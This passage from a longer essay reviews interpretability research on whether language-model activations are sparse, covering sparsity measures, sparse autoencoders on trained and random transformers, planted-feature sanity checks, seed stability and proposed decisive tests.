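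Extra information can make nonlinear causes identifiable. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* lists results for causes that are independent given an observed time stamp or class label. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives conditions under which causes are identifiable without either. These results also assume that the causes exist and have the required form.

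The theorems still allow a check, which is to compare the features found in separate training runs. The features should match if the data meet the theorems' conditions and the learning method works. If they don't match, either the data don't meet the conditions or the method failed, and we can only tell which by testing the method on data with known causes.

### Measuring sparsity in language models

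Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to test the sparse picture on language models' internal vectors. They used sparse coding to find a dictionary $\Phi$ and coefficients $a$ for each vector $x$, then computed a normalized loss:

$$\frac{\lVert x - \Phi a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|}{\lambda \max_i |a_i|}.$$

The numerator and the largest coefficient are averages over all samples, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If the reconstruction is perfect and each sample has $k$ equally strong features, the result is $k$. Weak features count for less, so coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give 2.

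They first tried this on artificial data with 256 dimensions and 1,024 features. The normalized loss tracked the true number of features, weighted by strength, up to about 20, and then levelled off. They also tried three kinds of data without sparse additive features:

- Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction.
- Heavy-tailed data, made by giving Gaussian vectors random lengths from a Cauchy distribution.
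- Data in which every coordinate has a fixed size and a random sign.

The normalized loss clearly separated all three from the sparse data. Counting nonzero coefficients did not reliably separate the heavy-tailed data from the sparse data. The heavy-tailed data were a well-chosen control because the entries of each vector share a random scale, like the contrast in a photograph.

Deng and colleagues then measured the vectors stored for each token in several small language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The normalized loss was much lower than for a standard Gaussian, and the dictionaries explained over 90% of the variance. In four BERT models run on Wikipedia abstracts, every layer looked sparse, and the first and last layers were generally the sparsest.

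The weak point is the Gaussian data used for comparison, which vary equally in all directions. Gaussian data that varied in only 20 directions would score about 7 if the dictionary had a pair of atoms for each direction, even though every sample varies in all 20. A fairer comparison would give the artificial data the same correlations as the model's vectors.

The token vectors also describe single tokens, so they say little about how many features a whole passage has.

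### Autoencoders on random networks

If a sparse autoencoder finds features that a network has learned, it should do much worse on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. (A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models.) They trained autoencoders with 32 active units on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights.

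To score a unit, one language model wrote a description of the text that activated it. A language model then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens really activated the unit. In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. Scores fell almost to chance in a further control that replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

A possible explanation, suggested by the noise control, is that a random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can find a unit for "violin" even though the network has learned nothing about music. Units in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while units in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The description scores didn't capture this difference.

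This counts against using the scores as evidence of learned features, but not against the data being sparse. One explanation Heap and colleagues consider is that text is already sparse and random networks preserve its structure. Multiplying a sparse sum by a matrix changes the atoms but not their coefficients.

Alternatively, random networks may create sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed sparse artificial data and Gaussian data through a small random network. The sparse inputs were much easier to describe sparsely than the Gaussian inputs, but the difference between the outputs was small. An autoencoder could therefore find sparse structure in a network's activations that was absent from the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more for language models.

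### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find sparse causes that are known to exist. They generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active in each sample, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of units and average number of active units.

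When all the features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as one would expect in text, the best type recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, with about 71% of the variance explained. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

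An autoencoder can miss most of the features even when the data are sparse. Longer training may not help. When Plascencia doubled the training time on data with planted features, the typical cosine between a true feature and its closest atom rose only from 0.727 to 0.729.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while fixing some weights at random values or keeping the atoms close to random starting points. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.79 for reconstruction, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 for fully trained ones. Good scores therefore don't show that training found the right atoms. Like the planted features, this result is evidence against the method and its usual measures, but it isn't evidence for or against sparsity in text.

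*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that with the wrong number of active units, a false dictionary can reconstruct the data better than the true one. For example, suppose two perpendicular features of length one occur together in 50% of samples, and each occurs alone in 10%. If an autoencoder may use only one unit per sample, the true dictionary misses a feature in half of the samples, so its average squared error is 0.5. Tilting each of its atoms 39 degrees towards the other reduces the error to 0.09.

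The larger experiment used 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 active at once. An autoencoder with 11 active units learned the true features. With only five, it mixed them, but its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the true dictionary limited to five active units. With 18 active units, the autoencoder still learned many correct features but mixed others.

Mixed atoms overlap more, so the average overlap between atoms was lowest near the true number of active units. In autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when fewer than about 200 units were active. Simple classifiers limited to a few units also worked best when around 200 were active. Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active units.

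This counts against badly tuned autoencoders, but not against sparse data. If the estimate is right, about 200 of the 32,768 units should be active for each token. That is only 0.6% of the dictionary, but many more than the three or four discourse atoms that Arora and colleagues reported at a typical place in a text. The estimate assumes that true features exist. The rise in overlap would be evidence for them only if overlap didn't also rise for activations without sparse features.

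### The same data with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 units each on a small Pythia model. They trained both on the same data in the same order, but used different random seeds to set the starting weights. They then paired each unit in one autoencoder with a unit in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the patterns the two units detected and between the patterns they added to the reconstruction.

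The autoencoders shared only 42% of their units. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the units in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched units were easy to interpret, so a sensible description of a unit doesn't show that other autoencoders would learn it too.

Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the size of the coefficients learned more similar dictionaries than ones with a fixed number of active units. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between dictionaries to training, which can reach many different solutions. Since autoencoders also miss sparse features planted in the data, these differences are mainly evidence against treating any one dictionary as the true one.

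In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse dictionary on GPT-2 with 96 different seeds. Each dictionary had 16,384 units, with 64 active at a time. About 52% of the units reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable units had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable units as stable ones.

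Individual unstable units rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same directions in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions, 80 with random directions and 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders reliably found the 80, but the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to those 20 features. Any three patterns in a plane are linearly dependent, so different sparse codes can produce the same sample. The data were sparse by construction, but the dictionary was still unstable. A continuous circle would also span a plane, and each run could divide it differently. The instability is therefore not evidence for or against sparse data.

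The stable units are more informative, because most of the stability disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2. Stable units therefore reflect something the network learned, which the description scores of Heap and colleagues often failed to show.

Stability doesn't prove sparsity, though. Principal component analysis finds the same directions every time in Gaussian data with unequal variances, which have no sparse features. The unstable units were also active less than half as often as the stable ones, on average. So autoencoders are least reliable for rare features, which the sparse hypothesis depends on most.

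### Are features in the world or in the description?

A realist about latent features holds that they exist in the world and that a good method discovers them. Paulo and Belrose note that anyone who hopes to list every feature in a network must assume there is one objective way to divide it up. The best argument for realism is agreement between runs that could have disagreed. Half of the units in GPT-2 reappeared from nearly every random start, though no one had specified them in advance. Some causes of data also clearly exist apart from any model. For example, events in Panama led reporters to write about Noriega.

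An instrumentalist holds that a sparse dictionary need only be a useful description. Paulo and Belrose lean toward this view, calling the learned features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". The strongest argument for it is that different dictionaries can describe exactly the same data, as the two codes for dogs and other animals did, and only the penalty determines which one is learned. But instrumentalists still have to explain why sparse descriptions work better on photographs than on Gaussian static, which must be due to something in the photographs.

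A middle position is that data are sparse relative to a task and a grain, which is how finely someone divides the features. Paulo and Belrose suggest something similar by describing features as useful categories that people can divide further. Once the grain is fixed, people can check how sparse the data are, as they did with COCO's list of categories.

A feature can be important for one task and irrelevant for another. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested whether 512 of an autoencoder's most active units were linked to the sentiment of film reviews, positive or negative. The test compared each unit with an artificial copy that had similar correlations with the other units but no link of its own to sentiment. It selected 129 units, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

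Enkhbayar describes the remaining units as noise or spurious correlations, but a unit for punctuation could be real and have nothing to do with sentiment. Seven of the ten units with the strongest links were active in more than half of the inputs. Choosing the most active units favours common ones, but the result still shows that the most useful features for a task need not be rare.

The middle position fits these cases well. Its weakness is that researchers could choose the grain because it makes the data look sparse. To avoid this, they need to choose it on independent grounds, such as which objects people can name or which distinctions a task requires.

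### Tests that could decide

One useful test is to compare how much probability different models assign to new data. Berkes and colleagues did this for image patches, using models with different degrees of sparsity. For language-model activations, the comparison should also include Gaussian mixtures, models with a shared scale and models with continuous curves. If a sparse model did best with the same data and a similar number of adjustable parameters, that would be much better evidence that the data are sparse than a small reconstruction error.

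Reconstruction error doesn't include the bits needed to record which units are active. If all combinations are equally likely, specifying 64 units out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits per sample, before recording their strengths. A description with 64 fixed principal components doesn't need these bits, because it uses the same components every time. A probability model has to account for both the choice of units and their strengths. Comparing probability models can rule out poor descriptions of the data, but it can't distinguish between causes that produce the same distribution, such as the two descriptions of the Gaussian lamps.

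Researchers can test the method by planting causes in data. The test is most useful when they plant sparse causes in one case and non-sparse causes in another, with matching correlations and histograms. A method that produces sparse features in both cases can't provide evidence of sparsity in natural data. Researchers could also plant causes in real text, for example by adding an invented town to 1% of a newspaper's articles and checking whether the method finds it. Success would show that the method can find a rare cause among natural ones, though the natural ones could still have a different structure.

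Interventions can settle questions that observation can't. Switching off one of the Gaussian lamps removes only that lamp's pattern, which shows which description is right. Taking the dog away from the fence can also reveal occlusion by uncovering new edges.

For text, a writer could change one property of a passage, such as its tense, and keep the rest as similar as possible. If tense is one feature and the dictionary has learned it, only one of the passage's coefficients should change. If dozens change, the dictionary has split tense into smaller pieces or mixed it with other features.

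Researchers can change a unit in a language model and observe the effect on its output. In their survey, Shi and colleagues require this kind of evidence for the strongest claims about a network's features. But such an experiment shows what the network uses, which may differ from what caused the text. It also needs a control, since on a test of targeted edits, the randomly constrained autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.
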